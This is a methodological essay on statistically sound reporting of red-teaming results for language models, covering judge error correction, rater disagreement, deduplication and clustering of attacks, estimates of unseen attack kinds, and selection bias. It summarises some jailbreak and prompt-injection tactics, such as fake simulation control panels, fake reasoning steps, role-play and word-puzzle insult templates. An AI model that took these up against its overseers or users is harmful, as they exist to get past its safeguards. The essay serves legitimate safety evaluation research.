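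Schwinn and colleagues conclude that model judges do little better than chance in adversarial tests, but they tested the judges on a difficult subset of outputs. Their 6,642 human labels cover only responses that another judge had flagged, which removed most of the obvious refusals. They then measured accuracy on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Judges would appear much more accurate on a whole collection, where most attempts plainly fail. The result still matters because the flagged responses are the ones counted in a success rate. Adding more judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong answer.

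A judge whose error rates differ between models can also make two equally safe models look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both models truly fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. But its TPR and FPR are 0.9 and 0.3 on one model and 0.76 and 0.16 on the other, so the observed failure rates are 60% and 46%. Reporting a judge's overall accuracy therefore isn't enough.

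Errors also vary by topic. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared automated judges with red-teaming experts on 600 jailbreak attempts and found that they agreed on 89%. But the judges missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks overall, with 33% of those in biology and 11.4% of those in cybersecurity missed. If attacks in both areas truly succeeded 20% of the time and the judges raised no false alarms, the reported rates would be 13.4% for biology and 17.7% for cybersecurity, so biology would look safer only because the judges missed more of its failures.

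### Correcting the rate with human labels

If TPR and FPR are known, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

a = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the *Rogan–Gladen estimator* from 1978, which epidemiologists use to correct for errors in screening tests. In the rare case above, it gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 1%.

In practice, TPR and FPR are estimates from a human-labelled sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both this sample and the main data. In simulations with a fairly poor judge and 200 human labels, these intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the judge's raw verdicts almost never did.

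When failures are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the FPR. If the labelled sample had put the FPR at 4% instead of 5%, the corrected rate would have been 2.2%. At 6%, it would have been below zero. Errors of this size are common when the sample contains 200 harmless conversations. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a model that decides whether points from different peer reviews are similar. The model wrongly matched three of 94 dissimilar pairs, an FPR of 3.2%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

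Estimating the TPR is even harder, because the missed failures are among the unflagged conversations. In the rare case, only ten of the 9,415 unflagged conversations are real failures. Reviewers who read a random sample of 200 would find no failures about four times in five, and might conclude that the judge misses nothing.

Having people label a random sample directly may be better than correcting a model judge's estimate. Lee and colleagues compare the two approaches using the same number of human labels. A corrected judge does best when the true rate is near 50% and the judge is very accurate. When failures are rare, as in the case above, their formula gives the corrected estimate almost seven times the variance of direct labelling. They also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses. None beat direct labelling there, although one judge did on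 an easier test.

The correction is also unreliable when the judge is barely better than chance. TPR − FPR is then close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies small errors. If the judge does worse than chance, the correction isn't valid.

*Prediction-powered inference* combines human labels and a model judge differently. It starts from the failure rate in a human-labelled sample and adjusts for how typical the judge's verdicts suggest that sample is:

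estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate on everything − judge's rate in sample)

Suppose that humans find failures in 6% of a random sample, and the judge flags 9% of the same sample but only 8% of the whole collection. The sample seems to have a slightly higher failure rate than the collection, so with λ at 0.5 the estimate falls to 5.5%. A version called PPI++ chooses λ from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate stays close to the human rate of 6%.

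*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested both methods on exam questions with known answers. In biology, one model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other, but one judge's raw verdicts showed it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with the same TPR and FPR for both models, widened that deficit to 33 points, because the judge was much worse at grading the more accurate model. PPI++ correctly showed that model ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. Fiedler adds that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) had already found PPI++ more precise than Rogan–Gladen.

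Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it still works if the labelled sample has a different failure rate from the main data, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. This is useful when the labels come from an older dataset. With a red-team collection, researchers can usually label a fresh random sample of each model's conversations. That meets the main requirement of PPI++ and avoids assuming that the judge's error rates are the same for every model, so PPI++ is generally the better choice. Fiedler recommends reporting TPR and FPR separately for each model, and making a weaker claim if these rates differ substantially between models.

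### When disagreement follows raters' backgrounds

All these corrections treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. The usual rule is a majority vote, which works well if disagreement comes from carelessness but badly if some people recognise a harm that others miss.

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 US raters from a range of ethnic and age groups rate the same 350 adversarial conversations, and removed 19 of the raters for poor work. The majority verdict differed from a safety expert's on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations only the expert said unsafe, and in 4% only the majority did.

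The remaining 104 raters included 23 who identified as Black or African American. If all 23 had called a conversation unsafe and everyone else had called it safe, the majority verdict would have been "safe" by 81 to 23. The published label would not have shown that one group had unanimously called the conversation unsafe.

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences in 8,360 red-team conversations with a Google model. When an attack targeted a demographic group, they usually assigned raters from that group but also collected some ratings from outsiders. Members of the targeted group said the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap that could easily be chance. Most conversations were rated only by group members or only by outsiders, so differences between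 the conversations may explain part of the hate speech gap.

The raters' written reasons suggest that group members and outsiders were looking for different things. Group members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive statement, and they gave the model more credit for refusals and disclaimers.

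Other disagreements came from unclear instructions. Raters differed over whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rule, and over whether the attacker was to blame for tricking the model. Better guidelines can settle questions like these. To help tell the two sources of disagreement apart, Weidinger and colleagues asked every rater to explain their ratings. If two raters' scores were at least two steps apart on a four-point scale, a third rater read both explanations and gave a separate rating. The researchers kept all three ratings.

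Agreement was still only moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 for yes-or-no judgments. Anyone reporting a hate speech rate from such data should therefore say whose judgments it reflects and give separate rates for raters in the targeted group and for everyone else.

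## Removing duplicates and grouping findings into kinds

Even if everyone agreed on which conversations were failures, counting them could overstate the number of distinct problems with the model. In Anthropic's 2022 data, Ganguli and colleagues found that some crowdworkers reused a template that asked for an insulting term for some target, starting with a given letter. With 20 groups of people and 26 letters, a worker could write 520 attacks this way. If all of them worked, they would arguably amount to only one finding, that the model supplies insults when the request looks like a word puzzle.

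Copies also distort success rates, because they give extra weight to whatever people chose to copy. Researchers who remove them need to apply the same rule to failures and successes. Suppose ten templates each work in 90 of 100 tries. If someone reduces the successes to one per template but keeps all the failures, 10 successes remain among 110 attempts, and the success rate falls from 90% to 9%.

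### Exact copies and edited copies

The simplest way to find copies is exact hashing. A hash function turns a text into a short fingerprint. Identical texts always get the same fingerprint, and changing a single character almost always produces a different one. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues used a hash function called MD5 to remove exact repeats, but only within each pairing of a model with a scenario. One text sent to all 13 models therefore still counted as 13 attempts. This makes sense for comparing models, since each model's response is a separate observation, but it means that the Arena's total of 8,648 successes is not a count of different attacks.

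Exact hashing rarely merges anything it shouldn't, as long as the hash covers the whole conversation and not just a short message such as "continue". But it misses copies with trivial edits. Such copies were common in the online game Tensor Trust (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, *Tensor Trust*, 2023). Each player wrote instructions telling a model to guard a virtual bank account, then tried to talk other players' models into granting access. Players could read every attack on their own account and reuse it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (*What Victims Take Away*, 2026) analysed all 563,349 attack records from the game, counting a text as reused if it matched the original apart from capital letters and spacing. Only 64% of these reuses matched character for character, so a hash of the raw text would have counted the other 36% as new attacks.

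Ignoring capitals and spacing left 271,378 distinct texts. To find copies with larger edits, Chen and colleagues cut each text into overlapping runs of five characters and compared the sets of runs. The *Jaccard similarity* of two sets A and B is the number of runs they share divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two texts have 100 different runs each and share 75 of them, their similarity is 75/125, or 0.6. Checking every pair would have taken about 37 billion comparisons, so Chen and colleagues used MinHash, a technique that estimates the similarity from a short summary of each text. They took the texts in order of first appearance. Each text joined the family whose founding text it most resembled if the similarity was at least 0.6, and otherwise started a new family. This produced 121,226 families, the largest with 1,667 texts.

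To check the threshold, a research assistant who did not know the study's questions compared 160 pairs of texts. The assistant judged all 130 pairs from within a family to be edited copies, and 98% of them used the same technique. The other 30 pairs fell into different families at a threshold of 0.6 but into the same family at 0.5. The assistant judged all of these to be edited copies too, and 73% used the same technique, so a threshold of 0.6 separates some copies.

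The choice of threshold can change a study's results as well as its counts. Chen and colleagues tested whether players who changed their defences after a break-in were then safer from the same attack. They measured how far the attack's success rate fell against those players, relative to its success against everyone else over the same period. The result depended heavily on what counted as "the same attack".

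| Rule for "the same attack" | Distinct attacks in the game | Relative fall in success after a new defence |
|---|---|---|
| Same text, ignoring capitals and spacing | 271,378 | 47.4 percentage points |
| Similarity of at least 0.8 | 163,976 | 37.8 points |
| Similarity of at least 0.6 | 121,226 | 24.5 points |
| Similarity of at least 0.5 | 98,695 | 16.5 points |

Players presumably wrote their new defences against the wording they had just seen, and the looser families include variants that still got through. All four figures support the conclusion that new defences helped, but reporting only one would make the size of the benefit look much more certain than it is.

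Matching by characters works badly on short templates like those in Anthropic's data. A request of 60 characters has 56 runs of five characters. If someone replaces a ten-letter word in the middle and the final letter, 15 of those runs change, so the two versions share 41 of the 71 runs found in either one. Their similarity is 0.58, and a threshold of 0.6 would treat them as unrelated.

Character matching merges long attacks that have nearly identical text, even when their harms are very different. Two attacks may share a page of text and differ only in the last line, where one asks an agent to open a garage door and the other asks for a patient's record. Character matching also misses paraphrases and translations, which may share almost no sequences of letters with the original.

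### Matching by meaning

Researchers use *embeddings* to catch paraphrases. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Cosine similarity* treats two lists as vectors and compares their directions. A score of 1 means they point the same way.

Dziemian and colleagues used embeddings to look for attacks that worked across scenarios with only minor changes. They linked any two successful attacks with a cosine similarity above 0.8, treated each connected group as a family, and kept the families that covered at least three scenarios. Five families remained. The largest had 63 attacks, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. In all 63, the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation and presented a fake control panel for the simulation. The other four families had between 6 and 19 attacks.

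One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest family. Three other families also came from one person each, and the fifth had 19 attacks from nine people.

Linking attacks this way can produce families whose members have little in common, because A may resemble B and B may resemble C even when A and C are quite different. If A and C each have a similarity of 0.8 to B, their similarity to each other can be as low as 0.28. In longer chains, the attacks at either end can be even less alike. Chen and colleagues avoided this by comparing every text with the founder of its family. Dziemian and colleagues reported the average similarity within each family, which helps to check for this problem. The average was 0.92 for the largest family, so its attacks are close to one another. Two other families averaged 0.83, and some of their pairs probably fall below the threshold.

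A more basic problem is that embeddings mostly capture what a text is about. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) point out in *SoK* that an attack's topic need not match how it works. A fake system message about invoices may be embedded closer to an honest email about invoices than to a fake system message about medical records. They merged 20 public datasets of prompt injections, removed exact copies and, where they could, separated the reusable part of each attack from the request it carried. They then instructed an embedding model to represent how a text was built instead of what it asked for. Agreement between the resulting clusters and the researchers' own labels was about halfway between chance and a perfect match, which would still leave a lot for people to check. Without that instruction, the same model's clusters matched the labels clearly less well.

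Researchers sometimes want to group findings by topic. Ganguli and colleagues embedded all 38,961 attacks in Anthropic's red-team dataset, plotted them on a two-dimensional map, and labelled the clusters they could see. One cluster contained 916 attempts to obtain personal information. A small one was about animal abuse, and another contained subtle attempts to get misinformation. This is a good way to notice subjects that nobody thought to list in advance, but people drew the cluster boundaries by eye, so the sizes are rough.

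### Grouping by tactic or by harm

Grouping by tactic requires a person or a model to say how each attack works. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) looked for jailbreak tactics in two large logs of chatbot conversations, from users whom nobody had asked to attack anything. GPT-4 read 16,854 harmful prompts and listed the tactics in each one, with a name and a definition for every new tactic, which produced 105,438 entries. The researchers then embedded the definitions, because GPT-4 often gave the same tactic very different names. Merging those above a similarity threshold of 0.75 left 5,688 clusters.

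They also applied the method to 500 prompts from HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data release that includes the 2022 crowdwork attacks, and found 884 entries but only 66 distinct tactics. These totals are not directly comparable with those from the chatbot logs, because a sample of 500 prompts will contain fewer tactics than one of 16,854. But the HH-RLHF prompts were also simpler. They averaged 1.8 tactics each, compared with 6.3 in the chatbot logs.

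The Arena's organisers began in much the same way and ended with 27 strategies. A model labelled every submission with up to eight strategies, producing over 150,000 labels. The organisers embedded the descriptions and sorted them into nearly 1,000 clusters. A model summarised ten examples from each cluster, and another model reduced the summaries to a short list, which the organisers edited by hand.

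The gap between 5,688 tactics and 27 strategies comes more from where each team stopped merging than from differences between the attackers. Damianakis and Psounis show each level of grouping, dividing six classes of prompt injection into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. They also compared 44 earlier classification schemes and found that some divide attacks by the attacker's goal, some by the route into the model, and some by how the text was generated. Counts of "attack types" from different reports therefore can't be added or compared unless the reports used the same scheme.

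Most attacks combine tactics, which makes success rates for individual tactics hard to interpret. Dziemian and colleagues checked all the attempts for the 27 strategies and found an average of four per attempt. Attempts that included fake reasoning steps, the top strategy, succeeded 4.3% of the time, compared with 3.2% overall. The other strategies in those attempts and the skill of the people who made them may explain part of this small gap. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that someone who sends many attempts with a single strategy will bias the figures. They found it "unclear what is the right way of deduplicating" such cases and left the data as it was.

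Automatic grouping can also leave much of a collection unsorted. Toyer and colleagues ran a topic model, which looks for words that tend to occur together, on 3,912 successful attacks from the first release of Tensor Trust. It produced 41 topics, which they reduced to 16 strategies by dropping incoherent topics and merging similar ones. The counts for these strategies, which they call "very rough estimates", add up to 1,839, so more than half of the successful attacks fit none of them.

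Grouping by harm usually starts from a fixed list. Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers label each of 1,000 conversations with up to two of 20 topics, such as hate speech or self-harm. Reviewers often chose "Other", so the list missed some of what attackers were trying to elicit.

Grouping by harm is almost useless for some collections. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports on a contest in which over 2,800 people wrote more than 600,000 prompts. The goal of each challenge was either to make the model print a set phrase or to make it reveal a hidden key. Grouping by harm would therefore put tens of thousands of successful prompts into only two groups. Schulhoff and colleagues sorted the prompts by technique instead.

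### Matching the grouping to the claim

The Arena's largest family, 63 attacks that use fake control panels, can count as one finding or as many, depending on the purpose. A developer who wants to train a model to ignore fake control panels can treat them as one problem, since a single fix may deal with all of them. A company deciding which tasks to give an agent can count them as 21 findings, one for each separate way the agent can do damage. All 63 came from one person, so they count only once in an estimate of how many people can break these models.

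The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's insult template. Someone studying the model's vulnerability to word puzzles should merge all 520 hypothetical attacks, but someone studying which groups the model will insult should keep the 20 groups separate, because merging them would hide which ones it insults.

Researchers who claim that a failure recurs across wordings should first merge edited copies and then count the different wordings that remain. If they claim that it recurs across users, they should count only the people who found it separately. Among successful attacks in Tensor Trust that made the model grant access directly, 23.2% used a text that the attacker had received from another player before first using it. A further 14.8% used a text from a family that the attacker had already received. A hundred players with the same attack may therefore represent only one discovery. The copies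 still matter for security because they show that an attack spreads easily, but they are weak evidence that users would run into the failure independently.

Sometimes the best choice is to leave a source out. Damianakis and Psounis excluded one competition, LLMail-Inject, from their main frequency counts because its near-identical templates would have dominated the results. They analysed a sample from it separately. If a source has to stay in, researchers can report the count at two or three thresholds, as Chen and colleagues did, and the number of people behind each large family.

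### Estimating the kinds that nobody has found yet

Once researchers have sorted the successes into kinds, they can estimate how many kinds the search has missed. They can't estimate this from the total number of successes alone. In the Arena, successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts until the end, which could happen even if everyone had switched to reusing old attacks.

Ecologists face the same problem when they catch insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they haven't yet caught. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied their methods to *fuzzing*, testing software by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Rare kinds provide most of the information about missing ones. A kind that has turned up 200 times was always unlikely to be missed, but if many kinds have turned up only once, there are probably others that by chance haven't turned up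 at all.

Let n be the number of successes, f₁ the number of kinds seen exactly once, and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. The *Good–Turing estimator*, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes, gives the chance that the next success will be of a new kind:

chance of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

The *Chao1 estimator* gives a minimum for the number of kinds not yet seen:

unseen kinds ≥ f₁² / (2f₂), approximately

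Suppose an event produces 1,000 successes, with 60 kinds seen once and 20 seen twice. The chance that the next success is of a new kind is 60/1,000, or 6%. The estimated minimum number of unseen kinds is 60²/(2 × 20), or 90. If the event found 210 kinds, it found at most 210 out of 300, or 70%. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which uses Chao1 to estimate how much music is missing from collections, explains that this share is a maximum because the estimate of what is missing is a minimum, so the true total could be higher.

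Böhme also gives a formula for the number of new kinds that further searching should find. With f₀ as the estimated number of unseen kinds, m more successes should reveal about

f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁ / (n·f₀ + f₁))^m]

In the example, another 1,000 successes would reveal about 44 of the 90 missing kinds. That would double the original sample, and the usual advice is not to extrapolate further.

These formulas need the full count for each kind. If someone has already reduced the data to one example per kind, every kind appears once, and the Good–Turing estimate is a meaningless 100%. The results are also very sensitive to the grouping. If a looser threshold moved 30 of the 60 single cases into common kinds and changed nothing else, the chance of a new kind would halve to 3%, and the minimum number of unseen kinds would drop from 90 to about 22. Judging errors can also distort the results, because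 a harmless response flagged by mistake will often look unlike any real failure and so count as a new kind. With only 60 single cases here, it is worth having a person read them all before using the formulas.

Even "at least 90" may be too high. Böhme ran a fuzzer for a week on a program that reads images and counted the different paths it triggered through the code. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, and Chao1 put the minimum total at about 6,370. After 24 hours, that estimate had fallen to about 5,200. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimate was 5,408, nearly 1,000 below the supposed minimum at 12 hours.

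One likely reason is that the fuzzer builds on inputs that have already produced something new, while the formulas assume that the chance of finding each kind stays about the same. People adapt at least as much. In Tensor Trust, most players began by asking for access, then took up a role-play, and later switched to a rare word that confused the model. A participant who finds a new kind of attack and immediately uses it 40 times also removes it from the count of kinds seen once, which makes the search look more complete than it is. One remedy is to count participants instead of successes, so that an attack one person used 40 times still counts as rare. Then f₁ is the number of kinds that only one person found, and f₂ is the number that exactly two people found.

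Böhme stresses that the estimates apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. For a red-teaming event, the estimates describe what the same crowd would find if it kept searching with the same tasks, rewards and models. They exclude anything this crowd would never try, such as the role-play attacks missing from Anthropic's data. A different crowd may find very different things. The two chatbot logs in *WildTeaming at Scale* produced 2,526 and 3,903 clusters of tactics separately and 5,688 together, so they had few in common. However, fine-grained grouping also tends to make overlap look small.

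The estimates describe successful attacks, not use by the public. The 6% in the example is a share of those attacks, and some of the 90 missing kinds might never occur in ordinary use.

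## Who took part, and what reweighting can repair

The success rate in a red-team collection depends on the crowd as well as the model. *Selection bias* is error that arises because the people who took part, or the things they tried, differ from the population a claim is about. It can enter when people decide whether to join, how long to stay, which goals and models to attack, and which attempts to submit. Pay, prizes and time limits influence all four decisions.

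### Who joins and who stays

Ganguli and colleagues asked Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers to fill in a demographic survey, and 115 did. They report that 66% of respondents had at least a college degree, compared with 33% of the US public, although the figures in their table add up to 64%. No respondent gave an age under 25, and only one identified as Hispanic. The 209 people who skipped the survey may have differed from those who answered. The data were anonymous, so Ganguli and colleagues could not check whether graduates attacked the models differently from everyone else.

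The 50 or so workers who stayed longest made some 80% of the attacks, so they had far more influence on the data than the rest. They made roughly 620 attacks each, while the others averaged about 28. Ganguli and colleagues attribute the template attacks to the fixed pay per set, which rewarded speed.

When a few people make most of the attempts, an average over attempts can differ a lot from an average over people. If the 50 busiest workers succeeded in 20% of their attempts and the other 274 in 40%, the success rate over all attempts would be 24%, but the average worker's rate would be 37%. Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers were much more effective than others, but their main comparison of the models hardly changed when they adjusted for this and for the most prolific workers.

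Contributions to the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena were similarly skewed, and Dziemian and colleagues warn that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on the results. The Arena ran for three weeks with cash prizes, and its participants averaged 585 attempts each. Participants at DEF CON in 2023 had 50 minutes per session and averaged about eight attempts. A time limit stops anyone from dominating in a single session, but it also rules out attacks that take hours to develop, so a low success rate on a hard challenge may only mean that people ran out of time.

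The table adds the project from Weidinger and colleagues' *STAR*, which paid people for their time so that they had no reason to rush.

| Collection | Reward | Average attempts per person | Share of attempts judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic crowdwork, 2022 | Mostly a fixed sum per five conversations | 120 | All |
| DEF CON challenge, 2023 | Points, with prizes for the top three | 8 | 37% |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Cash prizes | 585 | 25% |
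| STAR, 2024 | Pay for time spent | 37 | All |

Conversations in STAR averaged 16 turns, while most of Anthropic's had one to four. Pay probably explains only part of the difference, because STAR's instructions encouraged 10 to 15 turns and Anthropic's called for four.

### Which goals, models and attempts people choose

Weidinger and colleagues compared what people attack under different instructions. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each of three red-teaming collections, added 3,165 real conversations that chatbot users had flagged for bad behaviour, and sorted them all into 20 topics. Anthropic's workers, who could choose any subject, concentrated on malicious requests and sexually explicit stories. DEF CON participants often went after passwords, personal data and financial details, which reflects the event's list of challenges. Requests for advice or recommendations made up about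 30% of the flagged conversations, compared with less than 1.5% of each red-teaming sample.

Participants in the Arena also chose which model to attack. Randomised pseudonyms kept people from choosing by reputation, but anyone who found an easy target could stay with it. With 130 to 160 participants on most models, the average person tried only about four of the 13. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model, drew close to the average number of attempts, so the totals show no obvious rush to the easiest target. Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest to break, drew about 40% fewer attempts than Gemini, perhaps because some people gave up on it.

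Participants' last choice is which attempts to submit. People who earn points or prizes only for successes have little reason to submit a failure or a doubtful case, and someone with five minutes left would probably rather try another challenge. Organisers can avoid this selection by having every attempt judged, as in Anthropic's project and STAR.

### What random assignment secures

Anthropic's random assignment made the comparison between its models fair, but only for that crowd of workers. A different crowd could reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose experts succeed in 10% of attempts against model A and 8% against model B, while novices succeed in 2% against A and 4% against B. The table shows the overall rates for two crowds.

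| Share of attempts by experts | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.2% | 7.6% | B |
| 5% | 2.4% | 4.2% | A |

Random assignment would give the correct ranking for each crowd. A company that tested with the first crowd but released to the second would choose the wrong model.

### How a small correlation ruins a large sample

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for how far a self-selected sample is from the truth. If n people from a population of N take part, and f = n/N, then

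sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The standard deviation σ measures how much the quantity of interest varies across the population. The *data defect correlation*, ρ, is the correlation across the population between taking part and that quantity. If people who can break a model are more likely to take part, ρ is positive and the sample's success rate is too high. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any sample in which the recorded values are correct.

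Take a model with 100 million users, of whom 2,244 volunteer to attack it, as many as took part at DEF CON. For simplicity, each makes one attempt. Even a random sample has a small correlation by chance, typically about 1/√N, which is 0.0001 here. If the volunteers' correlation is 0.001, their average is about ten times as far from the truth as that of a random sample of the same size. A random sample's error shrinks with the square root of its size, so an error ten times as large makes the volunteers worth only a hundredth of their number, or about 22 random draws. Meng's formula for the effective sample size gives the same answer:

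effective sample size ≈ f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

When so few people take part, even a correlation of 0.001 represents a strong bias. If 5% of all users could break the model, that correlation would mean that those users were about twice as likely to volunteer as everyone else. The success rate measured at the event would then be 9.6%.

Recruiting more people in the same way would not correct the reported rate. With 22,440 volunteers and the same two-to-one tendency, it would still be 9.6%. The correlation would rise to about 0.003, and the effective sample size would still be 22. But the usual margin of error would shrink from 1.2 percentage points to 0.4, making the wrong figure look more reliable. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

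Calculating ρ requires an outside benchmark, such as an election result, because the sample contains only people who took part. Meng compared a large survey with the result of the 2016 US presidential election and found a correlation of about −0.005 for Trump voters, who were slightly less likely to report their choice. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

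### The vaccine surveys

The COVID-19 vaccination campaign provided another benchmark, because the US government published counts of adults who had received a first dose. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared these counts with three online surveys. In May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses every two weeks was 14 points too high. A panel run by the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos, with about 1,000 responses per wave, was about 4 points too high, and its confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April, the Facebook survey's weekly estimate was only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people.

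The panel did better because Ipsos drew its members from a random sample of postal addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had neither. Its small size doesn't explain the result, since Bradley and colleagues also checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys and two of them missed the benchmark. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 surveys in Germany differed significantly from the official vaccination rate for people aged 18 to 59, with a median error of 9.8 points.

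In *Big data, big problems* (2021), Reinhart and Tibshirani, who ran the Facebook survey, responded to an earlier draft by Bradley and colleagues. They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination. But they argue that an effective sample size of 10 or 20 applies only to estimating a national average, and that they had designed the survey to compare places and detect changes. In their simulations, a random sample needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as their survey did in late March 2021, when the states were hard to tell apart, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer.

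By the same reasoning, a skewed crowd may still rank models well if the skew raises every model's success rate by a similar amount. Models A and B show that this isn't always the case. Bradley and colleagues found that the Facebook survey also substantially overestimated how fast vaccination was rising, although its designers considered measuring change over time one of its strengths. Reinhart and Tibshirani reply that this can happen even when each group's willingness to respond stays the same, because the gap between the groups widens as more people get vaccinated.

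They also object that ρ, when calculated from a benchmark, includes errors unrelated to who took part. In one of their examples, an interviewer visits a random sample and is so intimidating that everyone claims to be vaccinated. The calculated ρ would be large even though the sample was random. A red-team judge who flags too many harmless responses would have the same effect, so organisers need to correct judging errors before attributing a large ρ to who took part.

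### Reweighting a crowd

If organisers know that their crowd contains too many experts, they can give each group the share of the result that it has in the target population. In the earlier example, experts made 90% of the attempts on model A and the overall rate was 9.2%. If experts make up 5% of the target population, the reweighted rate is

0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.4%

Each attempt by an expert now counts as 0.056 attempts, and each attempt by a novice counts as 9.5.

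The result depends heavily on the few novices. If the event collected 2,000 attempts, only 200 came from novices and only four of those succeeded. With eight successes instead of four, the reweighted rate would have been 4.3%. Meng shows that unequal weights increase the variance by a factor of about 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Here the factor is about nine, so the 2,000 attempts give about as much precision as 220 equally weighted ones. Allowing for clustered errors, which arise when one person makes many of the attempts, would lower that number further.

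Reweighting also needs a reliable figure for each group's share of the target population. Nobody has counted the experts among the people who attack chatbots, so the 5% is a guess. The reweighted rate would be 2.1% if the true share were 1%, and 3.6% if it were 20%. Reporting such a range is better than reporting a single figure. Reweighting is also possible only if organisers recorded each participant's group. Ganguli and colleagues could not link the demographic survey to the attacks, so nobody can reweight their data by education.

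Even with good records, weighting assumes that the people who took part resemble the rest of their group. Novices who attend a hacker convention are probably better at breaking models than novices who stay at home. If the novices at home would succeed in only 0.5% of attempts, the correct answer in the example would be about 1%, and weighting by skill would not reveal the error.

The vaccine surveys show that this problem is serious in practice. The Facebook survey weighted for age and gender but not for education or race. After weighting, people with no education beyond high school made up 21% of its sample, compared with 39% of US adults. The Census Bureau did weight for education and race, but its estimate was still more than ten points too high. Bradley and colleagues then reweighted one wave of the Axios–Ipsos panel using only age and gender, as in the Facebook survey. The panel's estimate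 was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey over the same period. Most of the difference must therefore have come from something other than the weights, such as recruitment or question wording.

### Multilevel regression with poststratification

The arithmetic is easy with two groups, but an organiser adjusting for skill, age and language together might have 60, some with only two or three attempts. *Multilevel regression with poststratification* (MRP) is a polling method for this situation.

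The first step is a regression that predicts each group's success rate from its characteristics. It might assume, for example, that being a novice lowers the success rate by a similar amount in every language. The model then combines this prediction with the group's own results, relying more on the prediction when the group is small. In a simplified version, the estimate for a group with n attempts is

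(n × group's own rate + k × predicted rate) / (n + k)

The constant k is large if groups' rates tend to be close to their predicted rates and small if they tend to be far from them. If k is 50 and the predicted rate is 4%, a group with one success in two attempts gets an estimate of 5.8% instead of 50%. A group with 20 successes in 200 attempts gets 8.8%, which is much closer to its own rate of 10%.

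The second step, poststratification, multiplies each group's estimate by the group's share of the target population and adds the results, as in the example with experts and novices.

MRP makes better use of small groups than simple weighting does, but it needs more information about the population. For example, it needs the number of novices who speak Spanish, not just the total numbers of novices and Spanish speakers. It still assumes that participants resemble the non-participants in their group. It also assumes that the regression is right about groups with little data, and the estimate for a group with no participants comes entirely from the regression. Bradley and colleagues suggest that such methods may work better on small, high-quality samples, but they consider it an open question whether the results would beat those of a large, biased survey.

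### Attacks that nobody tried

Weights can make a rare kind of attack count for more, but they can't add a kind that is missing from the sample. In the comparison by Weidinger and colleagues, a topic covering image analysis and software accounted for 426 of the 3,165 conversations that real users had flagged, or 13%. The Anthropic sample contained one conversation on that topic, the DEF CON sample had 11, and STAR had none.

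Giving this topic a 13% share of the Anthropic sample would mean counting a single conversation roughly 500 times. STAR has no conversations on the topic to reweight. The flagged conversations are complaints, so they don't show the mix of real requests either, but they do show that users met failures on this topic that red teamers hardly looked for. This is partly because STAR's participants could not upload documents, while many real users can.

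Anthropic's staff found role-play attacks that appeared in none of the crowdworkers' conversations, and no demographic adjustment would have added them. MRP could estimate how often role-play works only by assuming that it succeeds about as often as the attacks people did try. That would be a poor assumption, because a new kind of attack may get past defences that stop the known ones.

### Recruiting and assigning people

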